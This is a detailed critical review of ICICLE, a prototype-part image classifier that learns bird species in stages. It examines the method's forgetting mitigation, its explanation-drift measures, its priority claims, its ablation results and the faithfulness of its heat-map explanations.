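# ICICLE: keeping prototype explanations stable while an image classifier learns new classes

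## Prototype explanations and the problem of learning new classes

ICICLE (Interpretable Class-InCremental LEarning) is a method for training image classifiers that learn new classes in stages and explain each decision by matching parts of the image to learned examples. Its first author is Dawid Rymarczyk of Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The co-authors are Bartosz Zieliński, also of Jagiellonian University, and Joost van de Weijer and Bartłomiej Twardowski of the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. They presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2023.

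Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) claim that *ICICLE* keeps the explanations of old classes more stable as new classes arrive, and that it is more accurate than the usual methods for reducing forgetting when those methods run on the same kind of network. Their claim to be the first to introduce interpretable class-incremental learning is harder to defend.

### Learning fifty birds at a time

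CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs, covers 200 species. In ordinary training, a network learns all 200 together. In class-incremental learning, it learns them in sequence, for example in four groups of 50, and must then be able to identify any of the 200. Each group, with its images, is a task. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a survey co-written by van de Weijer and Twardowski, defines tasks as sets of classes that do not overlap. The network can train on the current task's images repeatedly but cannot return to earlier ones, although some methods keep a small store of saved examples.

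ICICLE also rules out storing examples from earlier classes, which makes its setting exemplar-free. The survey notes that such a restriction can be practical, because a robot may have little memory and health legislation can forbid keeping patients' data for long.

A prototype network trained on one group of classes after another loses almost all its ability to recognise the earlier groups. Rymarczyk and colleagues trained one this way on 200 bird species, in four groups of 50. The final model recognised 75.9% of images from the last group and 0.7% from the first. These are task-aware accuracies, meaning that the model was given the group each image came from, so random guessing would have scored 2%. Task-agnostic accuracy, where the model must choose among all 200 species, was zero for the first three groups.

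This collapse is catastrophic forgetting, and Masana and colleagues trace it to several causes. Training on new birds overwrites weights the network needs to recognise the old ones, which also shifts its internal activations. The network is never trained on a species from the first group alongside one from the fourth, so it has no chance to learn to tell them apart. Its scores also tend to favour the classes it learned last. Freezing the whole network would prevent the overwriting but leave it barely able to learn anything new. Forgetting is still an open problem, and *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fundamental challenge.

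### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ICICLE modifies a network called ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) introduced ProtoPNet to imitate the reasoning of a birdwatcher, who might say that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like a clay-colored sparrow's.

An image first passes through the backbone, a convolutional network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. The backbone turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, each describing one region. Two 1×1 convolutions then transform each vector separately. The second ends in a sigmoid, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The grid is still 7 by 7, but its vectors now lie in the space where the network makes its comparisons.

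Next comes the prototype layer. It holds ten prototypes per class, so 2,000 for the 200 birds, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as one grid vector. The layer measures the distance d between a prototype p and each of the 49 grid vectors z, and converts it into a similarity:

sim(p, z) = log((d + 1) / (d + η))

Here η is a tiny positive number that keeps the ratio finite when d is zero. If η were 0.0001, a perfect match would score about 9.2, a distance of 1 would score 0.69 and a distance of 10 would score 0.10. So the score is very sensitive close to the prototype and almost flat far away from it. (Chen and colleagues use the squared distance, whereas the ICICLE paper prints the plain distance. The best-matching patch is the same either way, though the scores differ.)

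The 49 similarities for one prototype form its similarity map. Enlarging this map to the size of the photograph gives a heat map of where the image matches the prototype. To classify the image, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 values, which indicates whether the part occurs anywhere in the image.

The final layer computes a weighted sum of the prototype scores for each class. A prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If those were the only two prototypes, the starting weights would give the clay-colored sparrow 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. A softmax turns these totals into probabilities.

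Training uses only class labels, with no annotations of parts such as heads or wings. The objective combines the standard cross-entropy loss, which penalises wrong classifications, with two terms that shape the space around the prototypes. The cluster cost measures the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of its class, and training reduces this distance. The separation cost pushes the image's patches away from the nearest prototype of any other class. Without the separation cost and the negative weights, a "cardinal" prototype could represent a feature that many other birds in the collection share.

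Rymarczyk and colleagues divide the training into three phases:

1. Warm-up trains the 1×1 convolutions and the prototypes.
2. Joint learning trains the backbone together with them.
3. A convex optimisation adjusts the final layer, pushing the negative weights towards zero, so that the finished explanation consists of reasons for a class and not of reasons against its rivals.

This list leaves out a step that matters a great deal for the explanations. Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class, a separate stage they call projection. Zieliński's March 2023 slides, *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Part*, list it as "push" between the main training and the final adjustment. Because of projection, the network's designers can show a user a crop from a real photograph and say that this crop is the prototype.

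### Interpretability concept drift

A prototype is identical to its crop's vector only in the network as it was at projection. Training on the next 50 bird species changes the backbone, so the same photograph of a cardinal's wing produces different vectors. The stored prototype may also change. A prototype that responded to wings may then respond to tails or leaves. In the exemplar-free setting, nobody can repeat the projection because the cardinal photographs are no longer available.

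Rymarczyk and colleagues call this interpretability concept drift: for the same image, a prototype's similarity map differs before and after a later task. Their equation averages the absolute change over the grid:

ICD = mean over all cells (i, j) of | sim(pᵗ⁻¹, zᵗᵢⱼ) − sim(pᵗ, zᵗᵢⱼ) |

Here pᵗ⁻¹ and pᵗ are the prototype before and after task t, and zᵗᵢⱼ is the image's feature vector in cell (i, j). As written, the formula uses the same feature vector in both terms, so it would miss drift that comes from the backbone alone. The authors almost certainly don't intend this, because they define drift in words as a difference between the maps, and for a closely related formula they specify that the first similarity comes from the model stored before task t.

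This kind of drift can leave the classification unchanged. Suppose a wing prototype scores 4 on the wing and 1 on a patch of leaves, and after the next task the two values have swapped. The maximum is still 4, so the cardinal's total does not change, but the heat map now highlights the leaves. The equation gives a drift of 6/49, or about 0.12. If instead all 49 similarities fall by 0.5, the drift is 0.5, about four times as large, although the hottest cell has not moved. A single ICD value therefore does not show whether an explanation has moved to another part of the bird or only become fainter.

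Most of the field measures accuracy, which would not reveal the swap. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) criticises evaluation for still equating forgetting with a fall in task accuracy. To limit drift, ICICLE penalises changes in the old prototypes' similarities. It also places new prototypes near old ones and corrects for the bias towards recent classes.

### Why build the explanation in

Rymarczyk and colleagues argue against replacing prototypes with an ordinary black-box network whose decisions are explained afterwards, for instance with a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. Deep networks often reach the right answer for the wrong reason (the "Clever Hans" phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language), and such networks do well in training but poorly in use. An explanation fitted afterwards may misdescribe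 what the network did and, in their words, add "unnecessary authority to the black box". Prototypes take part in the computation itself, so the authors regard explanations made from them as faithful to the decision.

Chen and colleagues add that a heat map shows only which parts of an image a network used, while a prototype also shows what those parts resembled.

Zieliński makes a similar case for prototype methods in slides that do not mention ICICLE. Zieliński attributes the lack of interpretability to the black-box character of standard networks, warns that wrong decisions "can be costly and dangerous", and presents prototype methods as self-explainable. The slides also list two limits of ProtoPNet. It needs many prototypes because each belongs to a single class, and near-identical parts of two classes, such as the fenders of two cars, can end up far apart in the network's space. ICICLE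 also assigns each prototype to a single class.

Taking part in the computation guarantees that a similarity score affected the decision, but the argument is weaker than it looks because a person looking at the crop may still not understand what the score responded to. The ICICLE paper cites several critics of prototype explanations. It also concedes that people who expect to keep adding tasks may still prefer a black box with an explainer, giving up some fidelity for better performance.

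### Was ICICLE the first?

ICICLE says in its introduction that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had yet proposed an interpretable approach to continual learning, the broader field of learning tasks in sequence. Its list of contributions claims only to be first in interpretable class-incremental learning. Both claims depend heavily on what counts as interpretable.

The idea of protecting explanations during incremental training predates ICICLE. Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning without Memorizing*, worked in the same exemplar-free, class-incremental setting. They fed each new image to both the old and the new network, picked the old class that the new network scored highest, and penalised differences between the two networks' Grad-CAM saliency maps for that class. They had noticed that the standard penalty compares only class scores, so it could be the same whether the network's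 map for a dial telephone stayed on the right region or moved off it. ICICLE uses this method as a baseline.

Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020; published at ICLR 2021) went further in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, explicitly describing a "drift in explanations" that accompanies forgetting. They stored some old images with the saliency maps the network had originally produced for them, and penalised later departures from those maps. One of their tests used the same 200 birds, with 100 species in the first task and ten more in each of ten further tasks. They measured how often the hottest point of the map fell on the bird. The penalty brought fairly small gains, raising this figure from 54.0% to 58.5% with plain replay of old images, and from 72.7% to 74.2% when added to a stronger method called TOPIC. With TOPIC, however, the decline over the course of training became slightly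 worse, going from 0.9 to 2.1 points.

The ICICLE paper should have cited the work of Ebrahimi and colleagues but does not. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, credit that work with showing that a model can keep its accuracy while its explanations drift. They also object to its remedy because, if the network was already relying on the background when its map was stored, the penalty preserves that mistake. ICICLE also takes its targets from the previous model, so the objection plausibly applies to it.

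Still, both earlier methods explain black boxes after the fact, which the ICICLE paper expressly does not count as interpretable. A better counterexample is *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2022). A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the class from those scores, so its explanation is as much a part of the computation as ProtoPNet's. Marconato and colleagues trained such models continually, introduced two metrics for the loss of information about learned concepts, and found that saliency maps stayed more stable when training included concept labels. The ICICLE paper cites this work but classes it under "explainable posthoc methods", which is hard to reconcile with how a concept bottleneck model works.

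Narrowing the claim does not help much. Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models*, call the 2022 paper "an early effort" at concept-based incremental learning and cite it alongside ICICLE as a precedent for their own class-incremental tests. They criticize it on a different point, its assumption that every concept, including those for future classes, was available from the start. They criticize ICICLE for giving each new class its own separate set of concepts, which is close to the limitation Zieliński had listed for ProtoPNet.

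Other candidates are less clear-cut. Angelov and Soares (2019), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, described a classifier whose prototypes are training images. *Explainable Lifelong Stream Learning Based on "Glocal" Pairwise Fusion* (2023) credits it with an incremental algorithm that adds prototypes without retraining. But those prototypes are whole images, not parts, and using training images as prototypes is hard to reconcile with a ban on keeping old data. A month before ICICLE appeared online, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) posted *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, which describes a strategy for acquiring concepts and remembering them across tasks in systems that combine neural networks with explicit prior knowledge.

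Javadi and colleagues give ICICLE more credit for priority. They list it first among incremental learners that are interpretable by design and call it pioneering, though restricted to specific architectures and fine-grained datasets. Their list omits the 2022 concept bottleneck paper. "Pioneering" seems fair, but "first" is accurate only if the claim is narrower than either version, limited to incremental classifiers that explain their predictions through learned image parts and use no stored images or concept labels.

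## How ICICLE works and what each part contributes

ICICLE uses one backbone for the whole sequence of tasks and adds new prototypes for each task. The backbone is ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. When the 200 bird species are split into four tasks of 50, each task has its own prototype layer, with ten prototypes per species, and its own final layer. Each task therefore adds 500 prototypes, and the finished model has 2,000, the same number as a ProtoPNet trained on all the species at once.

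ICICLE lets the backbone and the old prototypes keep changing during later tasks and tries to limit the damage.

Rymarczyk and colleagues judged each part of the method by its effect on accuracy, mostly on the four-task bird test. They summarized the results as the mean of the four groups' accuracies after the last task. Random guessing would score 0.02 on the task-aware version and 0.005 on the task-agnostic one.

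### Final weights of 1 and 0

ICICLE keeps ProtoPNet's weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class, replaces the −0.5 for other classes with 0, and never trains the final layer, so a species' score is the sum of its ten prototypes' best-match scores.

Losing the negative weights does less harm than it might seem. Write S for the sum of one class's prototype scores and T for the sum over all classes. With ProtoPNet's starting weights, the class total is

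S − 0.5 × (T − S) = 1.5 × S − 0.5 × T

The last term is the same for every class, so it does not change the softmax output. ProtoPNet's starting weights are therefore equivalent to weights of 1.5 and 0. The softmax already penalises a patch that lies too close to another class's prototype, because a close match raises that class's total. Chen and colleagues intended the negative weights to serve this purpose.

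Negative weights matter once they become unequal, which can happen in ProtoPNet's last training phase. This phase minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the size of each negative weight, so a weight stays away from zero only if this lowers the cross-entropy by more than the penalty it adds.

In the incremental setting, this phase would have images of only the newest bird species. A strong negative weight between a new prototype and an old species would lower the loss on those images, and the harm would go undetected without images of the old species. Rymarczyk and colleagues plotted the weights over four tasks and found strong, uneven negative connections between tasks. Running the phase once at the end would not help either, because it would need images from all four tasks.

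A drawback of fixed weights is that in ICICLE, a prototype that responds to branches counts as much as one that responds to beaks. ProtoPNet, by contrast, also fine-tunes the positive weights in its last phase.

### The loss for each new task

The training loss has four terms: cross-entropy (weight 1.0), the cluster cost (0.8), the separation cost (−0.08) and ICICLE's new regularisation term (0.01). The separation cost has a negative weight because training should increase the distance this cost measures. The cluster and separation costs involve only the current task's prototypes, but the cross-entropy covers every class seen so far.

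ICICLE's use of cross-entropy over all classes is questionable. Masana and colleagues found that, without stored images, this loss causes significantly more forgetting than cross-entropy over the current classes alone. A likely reason is that every training image shows one of the new species, so the network can always reduce the loss by lowering the scores of the old ones. ICICLE's ablations don't test the narrower loss, so the regularisation term may be partly offsetting forgetting that the cross-entropy causes.

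### Keeping old similarities in place

Before task t begins, ICICLE stores a copy of the model. The regularisation term compares this copy with the model in training:

L_IR = sum over all cells (i, j) of | sim(pᵗ⁻¹, zᵗᵢⱼ) − sim(pᵗ, zᵗᵢⱼ) | · Sᵢⱼ

For an old prototype and a photograph from the new task, the stored model computes the first similarity and the current model computes the second. The printed symbols do not show this difference, here or in the drift formula. The mask S is 1 in the cells where the stored model finds the closest match and 0 elsewhere. ICICLE keeps 1/49 of the cells, which is one cell on a 7 by 7 grid.

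All these photographs show new species, so the term preserves how a cardinal-wing prototype responds to other birds' wings. It preserves the prototype's response to cardinals only to the extent that the network represents their wings similarly. Relying on this similarity is reasonable for birds but would be less so for classes with few parts in common.

The one-cell mask can also miss a shift in what a prototype responds to. Suppose a prototype scores 4 on a wing and 1 on some leaves, and after training it still scores 4 on the wing but 5 on the leaves. The heat map now peaks on the leaves, yet the penalty for this image is zero because it covers only the wing cell, where the score has not changed. Small changes can also accumulate, since ICICLE makes a new copy before each task. By the fourth task, the penalty protects the first task's prototypes as they stand after two more rounds of training.

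The penalty for moving a patch is larger when the patch closely matches a prototype. With natural logarithms and η = 0.0001, a patch at distance 0.1 from a prototype has a similarity of 2.397. If training moves it to distance 0.2, the similarity falls by about 0.61, to 1.791. If a patch moves from 2.0 to 2.1, the similarity falls by only about 0.016, from 0.405 to 0.389. The penalty for the same movement is therefore about 38 times larger near the prototype. This keeps clear matches roughly where they were and lets the network reuse the space around poor matches for new birds.

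Rymarczyk and colleagues took the idea from *Proto2Proto* (Keswani, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), a method for copying explanations between networks. It trains a smaller "student" prototype network to imitate a larger "teacher". Keswani and colleagues mentioned continual learning as a possible application. They call a patch active if it is the closest patch in the image to some prototype and lies within a set distance of it. Their method penalises differences between the teacher's and student's feature vectors at the active patches, and a separate loss keeps the student's prototypes close to the teacher's.

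In ICICLE the stored copy acts as the teacher, but the penalty applies to similarities instead of features. ICICLE also drops the distance limit, so every old prototype has one protected cell in every image, however bad the match. The shape of the similarity function largely makes up for this, because changes to a bad match add so little to the penalty. ICICLE has no separate loss for the prototypes' positions, so a prototype and the patches that match it can move together without penalty if the distances between them stay the same.

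Rymarczyk and colleagues compared three versions of the penalty, using randomly initialised prototypes and no correction for recency:

| What the penalty preserves | Task-aware accuracy | Task-agnostic accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature vectors | 0.507 | 0.261 |
| Distances to prototypes | 0.535 | 0.230 |
| Similarities to prototypes | 0.559 | 0.280 |

They attribute the result to flexibility. Preserving features forces the network to describe new birds as it did before. Preserving distances lets a feature vector move over a sphere centred on the prototype. Preserving similarities allows the same movement and also lets distant vectors move closer or farther away. The task-aware scores fit this explanation, but the task-agnostic ones fit it less well because preserving distances did worse than preserving features, the stricter penalty. The authors give no error margins for this comparison.

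The authors also reported no measure of drift for the three versions. A stricter penalty might keep the similarity maps steadier while lowering accuracy, so the comparison does not establish which version is best for explanations. Similarly, a mask protecting only the best-matching cell gave the highest accuracy, but they did not report how a wider mask would affect the maps. They tried penalty weights from 10 down to 0.0001. A weight that was too small led to more forgetting, and one that was too large made new birds harder to learn.

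### Starting new prototypes near old ones

ProtoPNet starts its prototypes at random. Rymarczyk and colleagues suspect that this fails in incremental learning because a new wing prototype may begin far from the existing ones, even though the wings of two species differ only slightly. ICICLE instead chooses starting points in the following steps:

1. It passes the new task's training images through the network and collects the feature vector of every patch.
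2. For each patch, it finds the similarity to the closest old prototype.
3. It keeps the half of the patches with the highest values (α = 0.5).
4. It groups these with KMeans++, a clustering method that spreads out its initial centres, and places one new prototype at the centre of each cluster.

For example, 1,500 training images would give 73,500 patches. ICICLE would keep 36,750 of them and group them into 500 clusters, one for each new prototype. The paper does not explain how the cluster centres are assigned to species. The clustering as described does not use class labels, so the later training has to make each prototype characteristic of its species.

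They tested this against random initialisation, clustering all patches, and clustering only the patches far from old prototypes. Every test used the regularisation but not the recency correction.

| Starting points | Task-aware accuracy | Task-agnostic accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.559 | 0.280 |
| Patches far from old prototypes | 0.592 | 0.290 |
| All patches | 0.626 | 0.297 |
| Patches near old prototypes | 0.654 | 0.335 |

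Much of the task-aware gain comes from clustering alone. Clustering all patches raises accuracy by 0.067 over random initialisation, and restricting the clusters to patches close to old prototypes adds only 0.028. For task-agnostic accuracy, clustering adds 0.017 and the restriction adds a further 0.038. So closeness to old prototypes seems to help mainly when the model has to choose among all 200 species.

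Patches far from every old prototype tend to be background. If the old prototypes represent heads and wings, the remaining patches mostly show sky, water and leaves. Rymarczyk and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of prototypes initialized from such distant patches. One cluster contains prototypes from every task except the first, and they represent background or vague concepts. Such prototypes respond easily to images from other tasks. Chen and colleagues had already found that, in ordinary ProtoPNet, prototypes whose closest patches came from a mixture of classes usually showed background, and they could prune these prototypes automatically.

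ICICLE's method may therefore work partly by filtering out background. This filtering would depend on the quality of the first task's prototypes. If some of those prototypes had represented leaves, the method would have selected leaf patches as starting points for the next 50 species.

### Correcting the bias towards recent classes

Even with the regularisation, similarities to old prototypes fall as the model learns new tasks. Rymarczyk and colleagues attribute this mostly to changes in the backbone. In one run, after the second task, the model still recognised 74.0% of birds from the first group when told which group they belonged to, but only 8.9% when it had to choose among all 100 species it had learned so far. It could still tell the old species apart, but the lower similarities left their scores below those of the new ones.

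ICICLE corrects for this after the last task by adding a separate constant cₜ to the scores of each old task t. It has no images of old species to calibrate the constants on, so it uses images from the last task. It chooses each cₜ so that the best score from task t exceeds the best score from the last task for 10% of these images.

Suppose that for ten such images, the best task 4 score exceeds the best task 1 score by 1.2, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 4.0, 4.4, 5.0 and 6.2. For exactly one image to switch to task 1, the constant added to the task 1 scores must lie between 1.2 and 1.9, say 1.5. Now suppose a photograph of a cardinal, a task 1 species, scores 7.0 for cardinal and 8.1 for a task 4 species. The model would misclassify it without the constant, but adding 1.5 raises the cardinal score to 8.5, which makes the prediction correct.

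The constant is the same for every species in a task, so it doesn't change their order within the task or the task-aware accuracy. All the birds in the calibration set belong to the last task, so every prediction that switches to an old task is a mistake, and the 10% is the share of these mistakes that ICICLE allows. It applies this limit separately to each old task, so in the worst case 30% of the last task's images could be assigned to three old tasks.

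Rymarczyk and colleagues say they found by experiment that 10% was optimal. Finding the best value requires measuring accuracy on old species, so a user who cannot keep old images would have to take the value from a benchmark.

The supplement gives task-agnostic accuracies before and after the correction:

| Group of species | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | 0.028 | 0.233 | +0.205 |
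| Task 2 | 0.301 | 0.365 | +0.064 |
| Task 3 | 0.434 | 0.314 | −0.120 |
| Task 4 | 0.575 | 0.486 | −0.089 |
| Mean | 0.335 | 0.350 | +0.015 |

The first group gains a great deal, mostly at the expense of the third and fourth. (The authors write that all the other groups lost accuracy, but the second group gained. Their main text also gives the first group's final accuracy as 0.255 instead of 0.233.)

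The rise in the mean is much less certain. Rymarczyk and colleagues report another set of "before" accuracies (0.028, 0.484, 0.378 and 0.505) for what appears to be the same run, since the task-aware figures are identical. The mean of this set is 0.349, which would reduce the gain from 0.015 to 0.001. The researchers also label the "after" accuracies as a single run, but these match the three-run averages they report elsewhere to three decimal places. The table may be comparing one run with the average of three.

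Even a gain of 0.015 is small next to the reported error of ±0.053 on the final 0.350. That error is odd because the errors for the four groups range from 0.011 to 0.021, and if all of these are standard errors from the same runs, the error of the mean cannot exceed 0.017. A small gain could still be reliable, because the correction applies to an already trained model and much of the variation between runs would cancel out. Before-and-after figures for each run would be needed to show this. There is good evidence that the correction substantially raises accuracy on the first group, but little evidence that it improves the classifier overall.

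### The combined effect

Rymarczyk and colleagues also added the three mechanisms one at a time:

| Mechanisms in use | Task-aware accuracy | Task-agnostic accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.216 | 0.182 |
| Regularisation | 0.559 | 0.280 |
| Regularisation and initialisation | 0.654 | 0.335 |
| All three | 0.654 | 0.350 |

Regularisation contributes the most, accounting for 0.343 of the 0.438 total task-aware gain and 0.098 of the 0.168 total task-agnostic gain. The new initialisation adds a useful amount to both. The authors always added the mechanisms in this order, so they did not test the initialisation without regularisation. It might do little in that case, because placing a new prototype near an old one makes less sense if the old one can drift.

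The base network also affects accuracy. Rymarczyk and colleagues repeated the four-task test with TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet that uses orthogonality (vectors at right angles to one another) in constructing its prototypes. With TesNet, ICICLE reached 0.746 task-aware accuracy and 0.362 task-agnostic accuracy. Changing the network raised task-aware accuracy by 0.092, nearly as much as the new initialisation had, but raised task-agnostic accuracy by only 0.012.

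## Whether the explanations stay the same and whether they are faithful

Rymarczyk and colleagues used the four-task bird sequence to test whether prototypes stay the same as the model learns, which accuracy does not measure. For example, a cardinal's wing prototype should still respond to wings after the model has learned another 150 species. They compared the region a prototype highlighted when the model first learned it with the region it highlighted after later tasks. They measured the overlap with IoU (intersection over union), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Identical regions score 1 and regions with no overlap score 0.

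### Overlap after later tasks

The comparison covers ICICLE and four other ways of training the same kind of prototype network. Plain fine-tuning does nothing to prevent forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LWF) trains the new model to reproduce the old model's class scores on the new images. Learning without Memorizing (LWM), by Dhar and colleagues, adds a penalty for changes in a saliency map.

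| Method | Task 1 prototypes | Task 2 prototypes | Task 3 prototypes | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICICLE | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.728 |
| EWC | 0.192 | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.334 |
| LWM | 0.332 | 0.312 | 0.322 | 0.325 |
| LWF | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.077 | 0.188 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.151 |

The last column is not a simple average, which for ICICLE would be 0.733. The paper does not explain the calculation, but the numbers fit a weighting by how often each group of prototypes came up for checking. Task 1 prototypes have three later tasks to survive, task 2 prototypes have two and task 3 prototypes have one:

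(3 × 0.705 + 2 × 0.753 + 1 × 0.742) / 6 = 0.727

This is within 0.001 of the printed mean. The same weighting also comes within 0.001 for LWM and reproduces the other three means. The weighting makes little difference to ICICLE but affects the weaker methods. With a simple average, LWF (0.164) would fall below plain fine-tuning (0.175).

If the two regions have equal areas, an IoU of 0.728 means that they share about 84% of their area. EWC's 0.334 corresponds to 50%, and fine-tuning's 0.151 to 26%. The table has no error bars, but ICICLE's lead is large enough that it almost certainly ranks first, while the order of EWC and LWM is uncertain.

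LWM's low score is surprising because it is the only one of the four alternatives that protects a map. A likely reason is that it protects only one map per image, for a whole class. That map can stay the same even when the class's ten prototypes swap locations.

### Limits of the overlap test

The paper defines interpretability concept drift as the average change in similarity over the grid, but reports IoU instead. IoU is arguably the better measure of whether an explanation has moved to another part of the bird. However, calculating it requires a threshold to turn each similarity map into a region, and the paper does not give one. If the regions were the 10% of pixels with the highest similarity, two regions placed at random would score about 0.05, and a map whose similarities all fell evenly would still score 1. Similarities do fall in ICICLE, as its need for a recency correction shows.

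The test also favours ICICLE, the only method here trained to keep each old prototype's similarities in place, which is close to what IoU measures. The result is still informative because the penalty is narrower than IoU. The penalty covers one cell per prototype on photographs of new species and compares against the previous task, whereas IoU covers a whole region and compares against the task in which the model learned the prototype. However, the paper gives no IoU for ICICLE without its penalty.

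Rymarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen network would keep every old map, and they call freezing a robust baseline when the model knows which task an image belongs to. High overlap is therefore easy to achieve if the network stops learning. Overlap also doesn't measure the quality of an explanation, because a prototype that has always highlighted background leaves can score 1.

ICICLE also does not include a user study, so it is unknown whether people would notice the remaining drift or find an explanation with a score of 0.728 more useful than one with a score of 0.334.

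### Three meanings of "faithful"

Prototype explanations have a reputation for being faithful, but the word can refer to at least three properties:

- The prototype's score enters the decision.
- The highlighted region is the part of the image that produced the score.
- The map for a given image stays the same over time.

ICICLE's prototypes take part in its computation by design. Chen and colleagues contrasted this approach with earlier work that attached prototypes to a network without using them in its predictions.

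A small exception is that no prototype accounts for the constants that correct ICICLE's recency bias. The model can choose an old species because of its task's constant, and a list of matching parts would then be an incomplete explanation. Showing the constant alongside the prototype scores would fix this.

The IoU experiment measures only the third property. ICICLE's tests do not address the second, which a user is most likely to take for granted when looking at a heat map.

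### Whether the highlighted region produced the score

The feature vector for a cell in the 7 by 7 similarity map can also depend on pixels far outside the square that the cell covers in the photograph. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph therefore wrongly suggests that each cell describes only the pixels beneath it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. Rymarczyk and Zieliński are among the co-authors. For each test photograph, the benchmark does the following:

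1. It finds the prototype with the highest similarity and enlarges its map to the size of the image.
2. It draws the smallest rectangle around the hottest 10% of pixels, which is the box a user would see.
3. It alters only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score.
4. It runs the altered image through the network and compares the results.

If the box contained everything that mattered, the score would not change. Location change is 1 minus the IoU of the boxes before and after. Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity. Rank change is the increase in the number of other species' prototypes that score above this prototype. The benchmark also records the drop in accuracy.

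For an ordinary ProtoPNet with the ResNet-34 backbone that ICICLE also uses, the prototype's score on the 200 bird species fell by an average of 23.7%, even though nothing inside the box had changed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points.

Sacha and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is an alignment loss. The network processes each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and the loss penalises differences between the two similarity maps. The second remedy, masking augmentation, covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise.

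| ProtoPNet training | Location change | Rank change | Activation change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 24.0% | 13.5 | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Alignment loss | 18.3% | 4.8 | 2.9% | 73.3% | 66.5% |
| Masking augmentation | 16.7% | 1.8 | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Both | 8.5% | 1.6 | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The alignment loss has its highest tested weight, 10, in both rows that use it. Random masking seems the better choice because it produces much of the improvement by itself and raises accuracy, while the alignment loss adds about 40% to training time and lowers accuracy when used alone.

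The 23.7% is a worst case, because an optimiser chose the alterations and they were fairly strong. The surroundings may influence a score much less in an ordinary photograph. Still, the test refutes the natural reading of the heat map, which is that the surroundings have no influence at all.

Sacha and colleagues cite ICICLE but did not test it. Since it uses the same similarity function and backbone, it probably has the same weakness. Its regularisation would not help, because the penalty holds a similarity value in place regardless of which pixels produce it. A later task could therefore shift a wing prototype's evidence from the wing to the sky behind it without changing the heat map, and the IoU would still be perfect.

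ICICLE could use masking augmentation without breaking its rule against using images from earlier tasks, because the augmentation needs only the current task's images. Switching to TesNet might also help. Under the same attack, TesNet's score fell by only 3.4%, though its accuracy still dropped by 5.8 points. Sacha and colleagues tentatively attribute the small fall in score to TesNet's different similarity function.

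### Whether people and the network see the same likeness

Even if the box were accurate and the score really came from the wing, the explanation "this looks like that" would still mislead if the network's measure of similarity differed from a person's judgment. ICICLE acknowledges that its method inherits the known drawbacks of prototype networks, and two of the papers it cites there test for this mismatch.

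In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They found cases where the network rated patches as similar but a person would not, and cases of the reverse.

In the first experiment, they added noise to images of correctly classified birds, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, which is too little for people to notice. They optimised the noise to lower a head prototype's similarity at the head and raise it at the stomach. The prototype's similarity at the stomach then exceeded its original similarity at the head, yet the network still classified the birds correctly.

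In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEGs and left the images of the other 100 uncompressed. At test time, they gave the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photograph. The two looked nearly identical to people, but similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed version. The network had learned to use compression artefacts as a sign of certain species, which a heat map over a bird's head does not show.

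The JPEG result seems more worrying for incremental learning, because successive tasks may well come from different cameras or archives, and the images in each group of classes could then contain invisible traces of their source. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution, and report that adversarial training and data augmentation make ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. Their examples show that these failures occur, but not how common they are.

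*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 950 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. The studies used bird species so that few participants could rely on their own knowledge. When participants saw a single ProtoPNet prediction with its explanation, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones.

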